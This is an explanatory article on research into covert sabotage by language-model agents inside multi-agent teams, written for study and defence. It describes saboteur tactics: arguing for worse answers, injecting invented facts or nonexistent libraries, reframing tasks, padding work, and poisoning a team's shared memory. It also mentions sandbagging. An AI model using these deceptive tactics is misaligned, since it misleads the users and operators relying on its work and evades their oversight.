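# How language-model agents can covertly sabotage a team's answers, and why the damage depends on the task

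## Teams of language-model agents and the saboteur within

A multi-agent system is a team of artificial-intelligence agents that exchange messages to produce one result, such as a computer program or the answer to an exam question. Each agent runs on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In covert sabotage, an agent called the saboteur secretly works against the task while appearing to cooperate. Because the other members of the team, called honest agents, build on its messages, a single saboteur can make the team's result worse or more expensive. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) described four methods of covert sabotage in *Who's the Mole?* and planted saboteurs in small teams to measure the harm.

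### What an agent is, and why people combine several

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, define an agent as such a model inside software that lets it work in a loop, planning a step, acting through its tools and observing the outcome before planning again. The tools may include a web browser or a program that runs code. Many agents in sabotage experiments are simpler, little more than a model with a role description and a turn to speak. Two agents may run on the same model and still be separate participants, because each has its own instructions and can influence the other. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of agent teams, use the same criterion to distinguish agents.

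The usual argument for a team is that its members can divide the work and check one another, according to *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark built from the failures of agent teams. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents, all running a model from the AI company Anthropic, divided the work of reproducing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and finished in 28.7 hours.

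It is harder to establish how much the cooperation itself contributes. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in open-source software, while agents working independently found 21. But the cooperating agents used about four times as many tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure and bill a model's work. They also searched parts of the code that the independent agents were not told to examine. Within the same directories, the two approaches cost about the same per flaw. *ToMAS* likewise concludes that the simpler system generally wins at equal cost, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites tests of seven team designs that often gained very little over a single agent.

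When a team performs only slightly better than a single agent, a saboteur can erase its advantage by doing little damage. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* that teams beat single agents by about five points out of 100, and that one faulty member could wipe out that lead.

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found few that deliberately connected agents into teams. The main exception was coding, where commercial products already start helper agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

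### Three ways to arrange a team

A team needs a rule for turning many messages into one answer. The members can vote, a coordinator can decide, or the agents can pass a draft along until the last one releases it. Xie and colleagues built a team structure around each rule.

In a **decentralized** team, the agents are peers who discuss and vote. Suppose three agents receive a multiple-choice history question. One proposes an answer with reasons, the others read it and respond with their own, and after another round the team adopts the majority answer. A saboteur has one of the three votes, so it loses if both honest agents know the answer and stick to it. To win, it has to change an honest agent's mind or exploit a question that an honest agent already has wrong.

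A **centralized** team has a coordinator who assigns and collects the work. In the coding version that Xie and colleagues used, the coordinator plans a solution, an expert comments on the plan, the coordinator writes the program, an evaluator looks for bugs, and the coordinator revises the program and submits it. Martin's proof-writing team had the same general structure, with one lead and 999 helpers. A saboteur in the coordinator's role writes the team's answer, while one in the expert's role can only give advice.

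A **layered** team works in a chain of levels, from planning at the top to checking at the bottom. An analyst studies a programming problem and suggests an approach, a solver writes the code, and a validator corrects it and issues the team's final version without a vote.

These names do not always match across studies. Huang and colleagues compare linear, flat and hierarchical teams. Their flat team resembles a decentralized one, but in their hierarchical team an upper agent receives work from several agents who also talk among themselves. The layered team of Xie and colleagues, with its analyst, solver and validator, looks more like Huang's linear team than the hierarchical one. Structure affects how far a saboteur's influence spreads, so comparing the two studies by label alone would be misleading.

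### One hidden saboteur

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In the threat model of Xie and colleagues, every agent in the team runs on the same language model, and one is a saboteur. No agent can read another's instructions, so the honest agents can judge the saboteur only by its messages. Huang and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption, that the normal agents do not know a faulty one is present. The user can follow the conversation and see the result, but cannot see the private instructions or the hidden role.

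A saboteur could get into a team by several routes:

- **A planted role.** Whoever sets up the team writes the saboteur's instructions. Xie and colleagues give the example of a company that sells a multi-agent service and includes a role designed to burn tokens, for which the customer presumably pays.
- **Contaminated outside content.** An agent that was honest at the start reads a document, a database entry or the output of a tool, and text in it redirects the agent. Yang and colleagues treat an attacker who controls such content as distinct from one who controls a team member, because the outsider needs no seat in the team.
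- **A compromised model.** Training, rather than an instruction, produces the harmful behavior. Xie and colleagues do not list this route, but *Persuasion from Within* (2026), a study of debates among agents, trains its insider for the attack. Huang and colleagues describe a setting in which it could matter, where different companies supply the specialist agents in a team.

The compromised-model route fits a team that mixes models better than the team Xie and colleagues studied, in which all agents share one. Agents that share a model also share its faults, so a compromised model would not produce a single saboteur among honest agents. In their experiments, the saboteur is an ordinary copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with covert instructions and a randomly chosen place in the team. The experiments therefore test what a saboteur can do once inside the team, without estimating how likely one is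 to get in.

Xie and colleagues count an attack as successful if it weakens the team's work or makes it use more resources, while the saboteur keeps to its apparent role and writes naturally enough to be hard to recognize. They measured these conditions in separate experiments, recording accuracy and token use on six sets of tasks but testing detection on conversations from only one. A fall in accuracy in their results is therefore evidence of harm, but it doesn't show whether an observer would have missed the cause.

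They describe four methods. In *suboptimal fixation*, the saboteur keeps arguing for a defensible but inferior answer. In *fake injection*, it presents invented facts, standards or tools as established knowledge. In *reframing*, it gradually replaces the original question with a different one. In *execution delay*, it adds needless discussion or checking, so the team does more work for an answer that is about as good.

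### What the teams have to produce

Researchers measure the harm on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. For each team structure, Xie and colleagues randomly drew 100 questions from each of six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the team must produce | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | One option from a list, on questions of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | A match with the answer key |
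| MMLU-Pro | One option from a list, on harder questions of the same kind | A match with the answer key |
| GSM8K | The number that solves a school-level word problem | A match with the correct number |
| Arithmetic | The result of a calculation | A match with the correct number |
| HumanEval | A short Python program that does what a written description asks | Whether the first program submitted works correctly |
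| Biographies | A written account of a person's life | Xie and colleagues report a percentage but state no scoring rule |

The team chooses an answer in MMLU and MMLU-Pro and generates one in the rest. This differs from the distinction between single-answer and open-ended tasks, because a GSM8K team writes its answer from scratch but only one number is right. Biographies is clearly open-ended, since many different texts could be acceptable.

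HumanEval is hard to classify as open-ended or objective, because many programs can satisfy the same description but any given program either works or fails. Xie and colleagues group it with Biographies as open-ended generation, whereas Huang and colleagues call code generation a relatively objective task. The claim that open-ended tasks suffer more from sabotage depends a good deal on which classification is right.

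Huang and colleagues tested teams on all 164 HumanEval problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate, and 80 pairs of chatbot replies to compare. On each benchmark, the accuracy drop is the team's accuracy without a saboteur minus its accuracy with one, so a fall from 70 to 60 percent is a drop of 10 percentage points. On 100 questions, the standard error of a score near 60 percent is about five points, so a gap of two or three points between two conditions could easily be luck.

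### Sabotage, error and intent

The harm in covert sabotage is not visible in the text. A filter for dangerous content can often stop openly harmful output, such as abuse or instructions for making a weapon, by examining the message alone. But if an agent sabotages an exam answer by choosing option B when option C is correct, the message contains nothing dangerous for the filter to detect.

A lone model can also underperform on purpose, for example by hiding an ability during a test, which researchers often call sandbagging. Its answer is the final result, so it has nobody to persuade. A saboteur in a team usually has to persuade colleagues who might correct it. If it succeeds, those colleagues repeat the wrong answer, and the conversation looks like honest agreement.

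Honest error is much harder to separate from sabotage. For an agent, "intent" need mean no more than that its instructions or training direct it to spoil the result, and a single wrong answer is poor evidence of that. Honest teams are often wrong. The decentralized teams of Xie and colleagues missed 42 percent of MMLU-Pro questions without a saboteur and 54 percent with one that used suboptimal fixation. Suppose that one team in ten contains such a saboteur. After a single wrong answer, the probability that this team does is

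0.10 × 0.54 / (0.10 × 0.54 + 0.90 × 0.42) = 0.125,

so suspicion has risen only from 10 to 12.5 percent. An error on an easy task is more informative. On GSM8K, the same teams missed 4 percent of questions when honest and 33 percent under fake injection, and the same calculation gives 48 percent. Even then the team is slightly more likely to be honest than not, and an observer outside a laboratory would know neither the error rates nor the share of teams with a saboteur.

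Reading the conversation is of limited help in spotting a saboteur, because honest agents produce much of the same behavior. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The evidence the agents shared favored the worse option, while facts that only one agent held favored the better one. After discussing and voting, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time and groups running the other models 17 to 36 percent, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. No saboteur was present, but someone reading the discussions that went wrong would see agents settling on the worse option for plausible reasons, much as they would under suboptimal fixation.

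Other studies describe honest agents that cause the same kinds of failure as the remaining sabotage methods. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) observed agents that served different users and had to share a resource. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents made unsupported claims about other people. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) examines what models lose when they work in pairs, and lists a receiver that accepts its partner's wrong answer as one possible point of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows more than one label for each failure because a failure may have several causes. Reid and colleagues add that, depending on what the system logged, an investigator may have to reconstruct the chain of actions afterwards.

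Experimenters avoid this problem because they plant the saboteur themselves and can run the team without it. Intent may not matter at all for measuring damage. Huang and colleagues study "clumsy or even malicious" agents together, and one of their techniques alters an agent's messages after the agent has written them, which harms the team even though no member intended to. Yang and colleagues count lower accuracy as a security failure only if it breaches a property that the system was explicitly meant to protect.

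An operator responding to a bad result has to judge whether an agent was confused or sabotaging the team. A confused agent may need clearer instructions, while a saboteur may need to be removed, so a misjudgment could lead the operator to expel a useful agent or keep a harmful one. A pattern over many tasks would be better evidence of sabotage than a single bad result, especially if the same agent repeatedly pushed the team in a harmful direction and results improved when it was absent. Even this pattern would not prove sabotage, because an incompetent agent could produce it too.

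## Arguing for a worse answer

In suboptimal fixation, the saboteur gives advice that an honest colleague might also give. Xie and colleagues call the best answer a team could reach O* and a worse answer that still meets the task's requirements O'. The saboteur picks an O' that nobody can refute in a sentence or two, then defends it, often with good reasons, such as that it is safer or simpler than the alternative. Over the following turns, it keeps returning to the same trade-offs, plays down other options and cites only the evidence that favors O'. It succeeds if the team settles on O' before anyone has made the full case for O*, even if no single message wins the argument.

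In their coding example, a user asks for a program and the saboteur urges the team to guard it against every possible error. Python programmers do this with try-except blocks, which catch an error and let the program continue instead of crashing. A few such blocks are good practice. The team adds so many that the program works but is inefficient and hard to read, and the user complains that it is difficult to maintain. An honest agent that wanted to object would have to argue against each precaution separately, and each has a sensible reason behind it.

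The experiments used a cruder measure, accuracy. HumanEval counts a program as correct if it works, so the overprotected program could still get full marks. A multiple-choice question usually has no defensible second-best option, so O' is wrong. In an MMLU conversation that Xie and colleagues describe, the right answer is the Battle of Badr, but the saboteur argues for the Battle of Uhud, citing controversial historians and leaving out the counterarguments. Honest agents who know the history can rebut this argument, but they have no such fact to appeal to in the try-except case. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much quality a team loses when the worse answer is acceptable, which is the case the definition describes.

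### Why honest agents give way

A team is only useful if its members change their minds when a colleague has a better argument. In suboptimal fixation, an agent exploits that willingness by arguing for a worse answer, and several experiments have measured the effect.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models. Each model first answered questions alone. The researchers then repeated the questions it had got right, telling it that its peers had chosen a particular wrong answer. With one wrong peer, models switched to that answer on 11.2 percent of questions from MMLU, 36.5 percent from GPQA, which has hard science questions, and 42.5 percent from SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options. With four unanimous peers, the figures rose to 22.8, 54.8 and 71.0 percent.

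Some of those abandoned answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to defend. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that a model had already kept against one wrong peer. Four peers still overturned 14.7 percent of these on MMLU and 34.4 percent on GPQA.

Most of the peers' influence came from the bare statement that others had answered differently, and their manner had a smaller effect. The MMLU figure rose from 22.8 to 24.9 percent when the peers added a one-line reason, and fell to 18.6 percent when they said they were very certain. A saboteur that calmly gives reasons is therefore somewhat more likely to succeed than one that insists.

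Models yielded most often when they could not check the answer. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, they yielded less often in subjects they were better at, with a correlation of −0.92. On SimpleQA, they gave up 77.5 percent of correct answers that were numbers, compared with 59.8 percent of those that named a person. Model size made no detectable difference.

The plausibility of the wrong answer also matters, so the saboteur needs an O' it can defend. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on sentences with a missing word. Each model filled the blank 100 times to show which words it favored. It then chose between its favorite and an alternative, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked the alternative.

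When the other word was one the model sometimes wrote itself, one participant increased how often the model chose it by 22 percentage points, and ten participants increased it by 49. The increase with ten participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the word was far from the favorite in meaning, even ten participants had no effect.

The experiment covers only ten sentences, and the participants gave no reasons. But several words could reasonably fill most of the blanks. Suboptimal fixation involves a choice between two defensible options, so the experiment resembles it more closely than an exam question does.

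Making agents more stubborn is not much of a remedy. Hussain and Nielbo also tested models that had answered a question wrong, telling them that all their peers had chosen another answer, which was the correct one. Among the methods in which models answered quickly, every one that helped them keep correct answers also made them worse at accepting corrections. With Reflection, the strongest earlier method, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their correct MMLU answers but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. Asking models to reason step by step before answering improved both figures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only on MMLU subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it had the same trade-off as the other methods.

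### An early test with three agents

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave one agent in a team of three a wrong answer and told it to convince the others. All three answered independently in the first round. In the second and third rounds, they read one another's answers and could revise their own, while the researchers reminded the saboteur of the answer it had to defend. A majority vote decided the team's answer. The questions came from MMLU and three other multiple-choice sets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedMCQA (questions from medical entrance exams) and SCALR (US Supreme Court cases).

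From the first round to the last, the researchers tracked the accuracy of the majority vote and the saboteur's agreement with the honest agents. Agreement is the average share of honest agents that gave the same answer as the saboteur. If the saboteur persuades the others, accuracy should fall and agreement should rise.

| Questions | GPT-3.5, accuracy | GPT-3.5, agreement | GPT-4o, accuracy | GPT-4o, agreement |
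|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −29.6 | +27.5 | −6.0 | −10.0 |
| TruthfulQA | −25.6 | +40.1 | +2.6 | −10.4 |
| MedMCQA | −20.0 | +39.8 | −5.6 | −4.7 |
| SCALR | −22.2 | +35.0 | +8.8 | −5.9 |

*Change from the first round to the third, in percentage points.*

The honest GPT-3.5 agents moved toward the saboteur's answers on every set of questions. On MMLU, their accuracy fell from 61.6 percent before the discussion to 33.5 percent after it. The honest GPT-4o agents moved away from the saboteur's answers on every set, and the team's accuracy rose on two of them.

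The round-by-round figures make GPT-4o's resistance look less impressive, because its saboteur often answered correctly. On MMLU, the saboteur gave the correct answer to 33 percent of questions in the first round and 16 percent in the third, while the honest agents' accuracy fell only from 85 to 83.5 percent. Much of the fall in agreement therefore came from the saboteur abandoning correct answers it had shared with its colleagues, and the same change in its vote probably explains most of the team's six-point loss. Since GPT-4o played both parts, the experiment can't show whether it is hard to persuade or just bad at arguing for something false. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) describes a later design that avoids this problem by including a saboteur only if it reliably gives a wrong answer in the first round. The design also holds the saboteur to the same length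 limit as the other agents.

Amayuelas and colleagues also tried some obvious protections on TruthfulQA. They extended the debate to as many as nine rounds, but honest agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not return to the right one. Larger teams, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still fell from round to round. A warning that some agents might be trying to mislead the rest helped some models but not others.

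### One agent decides and five advise

In a centralized team, a saboteur may need to convince only the coordinator. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, using one coordinator and five advisers. Each adviser chose an answer and gave a reason, normally in one sentence. The coordinator read the question and all five replies, which were in random order, and then answered. Honest advisers tried to solve the problem, while the saboteurs all argued for the same wrong option.

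The researchers used six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The questions came from MMLU-Pro, from MetaTool, which tests whether a model uses a software tool when it should and chooses the right one, and from BBQ, which tests for social bias.

**Number of saboteurs.** Most models lost little accuracy with one or two saboteurs but much more with three. On science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 38 percent with five honest advisers, 34 percent when two of the five were saboteurs, 20 percent when three were, and 0.5 percent when all five were. Each question had ten options, so random guessing would have scored about 10 percent. The much lower score with five saboteurs shows that the decider was almost always following its advisers.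 The smaller Qwen model's accuracy fell steadily from the first saboteur onward. The larger Qwen model's accuracy dropped early when it had to judge whether a request called for a tool, from 57 percent to 41 percent with two saboteurs and 9 percent with three.

BBQ shows how much it matters whether the decider can check an answer. Each question comes in two versions. In the clear version, a short text contains the answer, such as which of two people threw a bottle. In the ambiguous version, the text lacks that information, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The table gives the accuracy of two deciders, GPT-4o and o4-mini, on questions about race and ethnicity. o4-mini is an OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. GPT-4o wrote the saboteurs' arguments for both deciders.

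| Saboteurs among the five advisers | GPT-4o, ambiguous | GPT-4o, clear | o4-mini, ambiguous | o4-mini, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 99% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 88% | 79% | 67% | 88% |
| 4 | 47% | 60% | 55% | 83% |
| 5 | 24% | 52% | 28% | 72% |

On ambiguous questions, the deciders' accuracy held steady while saboteurs were a minority, then dropped quickly as their number grew. On clear questions, some deciders' accuracy fell sooner, and the smaller Qwen model lost about five points to a single saboteur, but the total drop was usually smaller. A passage that settles the question seems to help the decider resist a unanimous group, though GPT-4o still ignored the passage about half the time.

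Reasoning also helped more on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. Against three or more saboteurs, the reasoning model o4-mini did noticeably better than GPT-4o on clear questions. On ambiguous ones, it did worse against three saboteurs and only slightly better against four or five. This fits Hussain and Nielbo's finding that reasoning protects a model when it can derive the answer itself.

The sudden drop at three saboteurs is weaker evidence of persuasion than it appears. Each added saboteur replaces an honest adviser, so three saboteurs give the wrong answer a majority, and a decider that only counted votes would fail at the same point. The instruction to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents" encouraged such counting. When Ko and colleagues asked for explanations in a separate test, one decider named the three advisers who had misled it and cited "the majority of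 the responses."

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports a similar rule in models of up to 14 billion parameters, which largely kept following a wrong group until the peers who gave the right answer approached a majority. Models of 27 billion parameters or more conformed less with each additional peer who disagreed with the group.

Holding the number of saboteurs constant is a better way to test whether the quality of an argument matters. The smaller Qwen model scored 29.9 percent on MMLU-Pro against three saboteurs running on the same model, and 22.6 percent when the larger Qwen model wrote the false arguments. When the larger model decided the answer, it scored 31.3 percent against saboteurs running on the larger model and 37.4 percent against saboteurs running on the smaller one.

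The saboteur's ability did not fully explain the damage. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o's arguments did less damage to either Qwen decider than the larger Qwen model's arguments did. Ko and colleagues attribute this to models finding arguments from their own family more persuasive. If they are right, a saboteur built on the same model as its teammates, as in the teams of Xie and colleagues, has an advantage. The pattern did not fully hold on BBQ, where GPT-4o misled the smaller Qwen decider slightly more than the larger Qwen model did.

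A single saboteur could do more harm by writing more. When Ko and colleagues extended its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, the larger Qwen decider's accuracy on clear BBQ questions about gender fell from 81 to 72 percent, while its accuracy on the ambiguous versions stayed at 99 percent. Most scores on MMLU-Pro and MetaTool changed by two points or less. Adding a second saboteur with a one-sentence argument did more damage to this decider, lowering its accuracy on the clear gender questions to 65 percent, although Ko and colleagues suggest that a long argument can be as disruptive as additional saboteurs.

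**Rhetorical style.** Three saboteurs either stressed their credentials, presented structured logic and evidence, or appealed to emotion. None of these styles further reduced the accuracy of the smaller Qwen decider, which rose slightly on some BBQ questions. Claims of expertise and structured logic lowered the larger decider's accuracy in every area of MMLU-Pro. All three styles lowered its accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions, by up to seven points, but made no difference on clear ones. This is the reverse of the result for length, but the two tests are hard to compare because the length test used one saboteur and this one used three.

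Each adviser in Ko and colleagues' experiment spoke only once, so the experiment lacks the repetition that defines suboptimal fixation. Its saboteurs could also invent sources, so some of the harm belongs under fake injection. Xie and colleagues' saboteur works alone, so the closest match is Ko and colleagues' condition with one saboteur, in which most deciders lost little or nothing. Yet Xie and colleagues found that one saboteur using suboptimal fixation lowered a decentralized team's MMLU score by 12 points. Their saboteur could speak over several rounds, and the agents it spoke to also voted. Either difference might explain the larger effect.

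### Right answers lost without a saboteur

Honest agents also talk one another out of correct answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran debates among three honest agents and compared the majority vote before and after two rounds of discussion. They tried ten combinations of three models, which were, from most to least able, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, discussion lowered the accuracy of all ten combinations, by 0.8 to 8 points. The largest loss was on MMLU, where a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40 to 28 percent.

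Discussion did raise accuracy on GSM8K's word problems in six of the ten teams, and it raised MMLU accuracy by 5.6 points in a team with one agent of each kind. But when Wynn and colleagues followed individual agents, they found more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to drop a correct answer when no other agent shared it. The researchers then told agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximize it, but this did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

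Other experiments suggest that whether debate helps or hurts accuracy depends on the models. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models debate whether a proposed solution to a problem was correct, and accuracy fell in every arrangement they tested. By contrast, *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports that when two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, began with different answers to a question about cause and effect, debate corrected a wrong answer far more often than it spoiled a right one.

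An honest agent that abandons a correct answer after hearing a saboteur might have abandoned it anyway. If honest agents abandon a correct answer in 5 out of 100 debates without a saboteur and in 20 out of 100 with one, the saboteur accounts for about 15 of the 20 losses, though readers of the conversations may not be able to tell which 15.

The accuracy drops that Xie and colleagues report already exclude losses from ordinary discussion, because their honest teams hold discussions too. Those losses are probably small in their teams anyway. When Wynn and colleagues had three agents debate using GPT-4o-mini, the model that Xie and colleagues used, accuracy changed by less than one point on each benchmark. The prompts were different, but that change is much smaller than a 12-point drop.

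The figures from Amayuelas and colleagues are more vulnerable to drift that would occur without a saboteur, because they compare the first and last rounds of the same debate. For GPT-3.5, the honest agents' 28-point fall on MMLU is more than twice the largest loss that Wynn and colleagues recorded in honest teams, so persuasion by the saboteur is the likelier explanation. GPT-4o's losses of about six points on MMLU and MedMCQA are within the range of losses in honest teams.

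A saboteur can lower a team's accuracy without persuading anyone, because it takes the place of an agent who might have voted correctly. Even a comparison with an honest team therefore does not isolate the effect of persuasion. To separate the two effects, researchers could also test a team with a silent member that always votes for a wrong answer, or count how often the honest agents change their answers. Xie and colleagues report the team's final accuracy but not how often agents changed their answers, so their results cannot show how much of the 12-point drop came from persuasion.

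## Supplying false facts and shifting the question

In fake injection, a saboteur gives the team false facts to reason from. In reframing, it shifts the question the team is trying to answer. Honest agents can then reason well and still deliver a bad result. Both tactics act earlier than arguing for a worse answer, which honest agents can argue against.

### How a false item becomes a premise

Xie and colleagues describe an attack in which the saboteur adds one false claim to the information the agents share. The attack succeeds once several agents use that claim as a valid premise. The claim can also be an invented norm or best practice, stated without hedging.

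In their example, a team is writing a program and the saboteur recommends a software library (a package of ready-made code) that does not exist. The other agents adopt it without looking it up. The program then fails when the user runs it, with an error that has no obvious cause.

The library becomes harder to question as the work goes on. At first it is one agent's suggestion, and a colleague could easily ask for a link. Once another agent has written code around it, the next agent to read the conversation sees that two colleagues have accepted the library and that the draft depends on it. Questioning the library now means throwing work away. Someone reading only the finished program can't tell that the library began as one agent's claim.

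A false fact can spread this way without a saboteur. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes 237 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that contained instructions for AI agents to install react-codeshift, a package nobody had published. A language model had apparently blended the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen traced the name to a single update in October 2025, which added 47 machine-written instruction files to one project with no sign of human review. In January 2026, Eriksen published an empty package under that name before an attacker could, and saw one to four downloads a day that appeared to come from agents following the instructions. Most of the 237 projects were direct copies of the original, so they don't represent 237 separate decisions to trust the name. But the name also survived when people reorganized the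 files and translated them into Japanese.

Li, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured the damage in teams. They prepared 108 realistic tasks, each with four to eight plausible but false arguments. A planning agent divided the work, other agents chose whom to consult, and a final agent wrote the result. The false arguments entered in the first round, through one agent's instructions, one agent's tool or a database that all the agents shared. The teams' success rate fell from 87.5 to 67.7 percent. A language model also rated from 0 to 10 how far each result served the purpose of the false claims, and the average rose from 1.3 to 4.7. The agents' messages scored higher with each round of discussion.

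The agents had some chance of catching these claims, because Li and colleagues define misinformation as content that contradicts what the model already knows. But telling agents to re-examine what they read raised the success rate by only one or two points. A separate correcting agent, which watched the most important channels and rewrote false messages, raised it by about 4 to 11 points, depending on the model. The correcting agent relies on its own model's knowledge, so it would probably be less effective against a false claim about something recent, such as last week's software release.

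### Doubting a liar and heeding a lone witness

An agent that cannot look up a fact can still compare what its colleagues report. Anthropic tested this in August 2026. In each run, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, and relied on four scripted scouts to describe surroundings it could not observe. Each scout reported some of the facts, such as a route's speed, but one lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable.

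Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple rules: averaging all the reports, and ignoring the liar as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. Newer models generally recovered more of the accuracy lost by trusting every scout.

A saboteur inside a team would be harder to catch than this scout, because it can lie about a subject on which no colleague has a report. If it alone claims to know a certain library, nothing in the conversation contradicts it. A saboteur could also defend its lies, which the scouts did not do. But the listener had no way to question the scouts or look anything up, and agents in a real team often can.

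Suspicion has a drawback, which Anthropic measured in the experiment on groups of four whose shared facts favored the worse of two options. The groups made decisions about matters such as hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 runs for each model. For a group to choose correctly, an agent with a decisive private fact had to recognize its importance and share it, and the others had to let it outweigh what they all believed. Every model except Claude Mythos 5 did worse than random guessing.

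Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found the same weakness in 15 models from other companies. Across 65 tasks, groups with divided evidence were right 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for a single agent that had all the evidence. The groups failed mostly because agents didn't share what they knew. When the researchers put everything each agent knew into its first message on 18 of the tasks, the accuracy of groups running GPT-4.1 rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent. Asking agents to share everything helped much less, with 46.7 percent accuracy in a test on three tasks.

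This makes it easy for a saboteur to do harm without stating anything false. If it holds the decisive fact, it can keep quiet, and its silence will look like that of the honest agents in these experiments. Forced disclosure would prevent this, provided the system writes out the facts. A saboteur that writes its own message could add an invented fact.

Anthropic concludes that no single level of trust solves both problems, which fits the trade-off Hussain and Nielbo found between resisting wrong peers and accepting corrections. Human institutions get around this by varying trust with the source and the circumstances. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with a stake in the outcome but protect a lone witness.

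Changing the procedure may work better than changing how trusting the agents are. Li, Naito and Shirado had each agent spend two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarized the strongest evidence and voted. Accuracy reached 73 to 80 percent in three models that had scored below 18 percent on the same tasks. But all the agents were honest, so the test does not show how well the procedure would work against invented evidence.

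Dissenting agents had mixed effects in a separate test. When Li, Naito and Shirado told one agent in four to take an adversarial stance, groups running GPT-4.1 improved from 23 to 49 percent because the objections stopped them from agreeing too soon. Groups running Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to 31 percent. An agent told to disagree is not a saboteur, but the results suggest that open opposition can help a team that agrees too easily. A saboteur has more to gain from seeming to agree.

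### A false claim from a successful past

In most experiments, the saboteur has to be in the conversation to influence it. Some teams, however, keep a shared memory of tasks they solved and reread the most relevant records when a new task arrives. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, showed that a saboteur can use this memory to affect a later task. The saboteur helps the team answer an earlier question correctly, but includes a false claim that bears on the later question. The team stores the whole conversation as a success. When the later question comes up, the honest agents read the false claim as part of their own team's experience.

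The main experiment used teams of three agents running GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents discussed each question for two rounds and then voted. Before each of 100 target questions from MMLU-Pro, TruthfulQA and MedMCQA, the team worked through ten other questions, which filled its memory. Ahn and Chang gave the saboteur one wrong answer to promote. They then took the questions that the team answered correctly without an attack and counted how many it answered with that wrong answer when attacked.

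| How the false claim reached the team | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The saboteur made it directly during the later task | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| It was in the team's memory, and the saboteur was absent | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| It was in the team's memory, and the saboteur drew attention to it | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

*Share of otherwise correct answers that changed to the saboteur's chosen wrong answer.*

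A record in memory did three to six times as much damage as the saboteur making the same claim directly. The TruthfulQA figures somewhat overstate the attack's effect, because each question had only two options and any wrong answer counted as the saboteur's. That does not explain the gap between the rows, and the other two datasets show the same pattern.

Honest agents often worked out the right answer but gave a wrong one. On one MMLU-Pro question, an agent correctly calculated a price of $4,210.78 but chose $4,738.42 because the old record seemed to apply to the case. When the saboteur made the same claim directly, an agent recalculated the price and attributed the saboteur's figure to an arithmetic error.

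A model that rejects a colleague's claim may still rely on what is in its memory. Teams running Google's Gemma 4 31B changed at most 7.6 percent of their correct answers in response to the direct claim, but 88 to 93 percent when the record was in memory and the saboteur was present. Ahn and Chang also measured how much probability the honest Gemma agents gave to the wrong answer. It was 61 percent with the record in memory, before the agents had read anything from the saboteur, and 3 percent when they heard only the direct claim.

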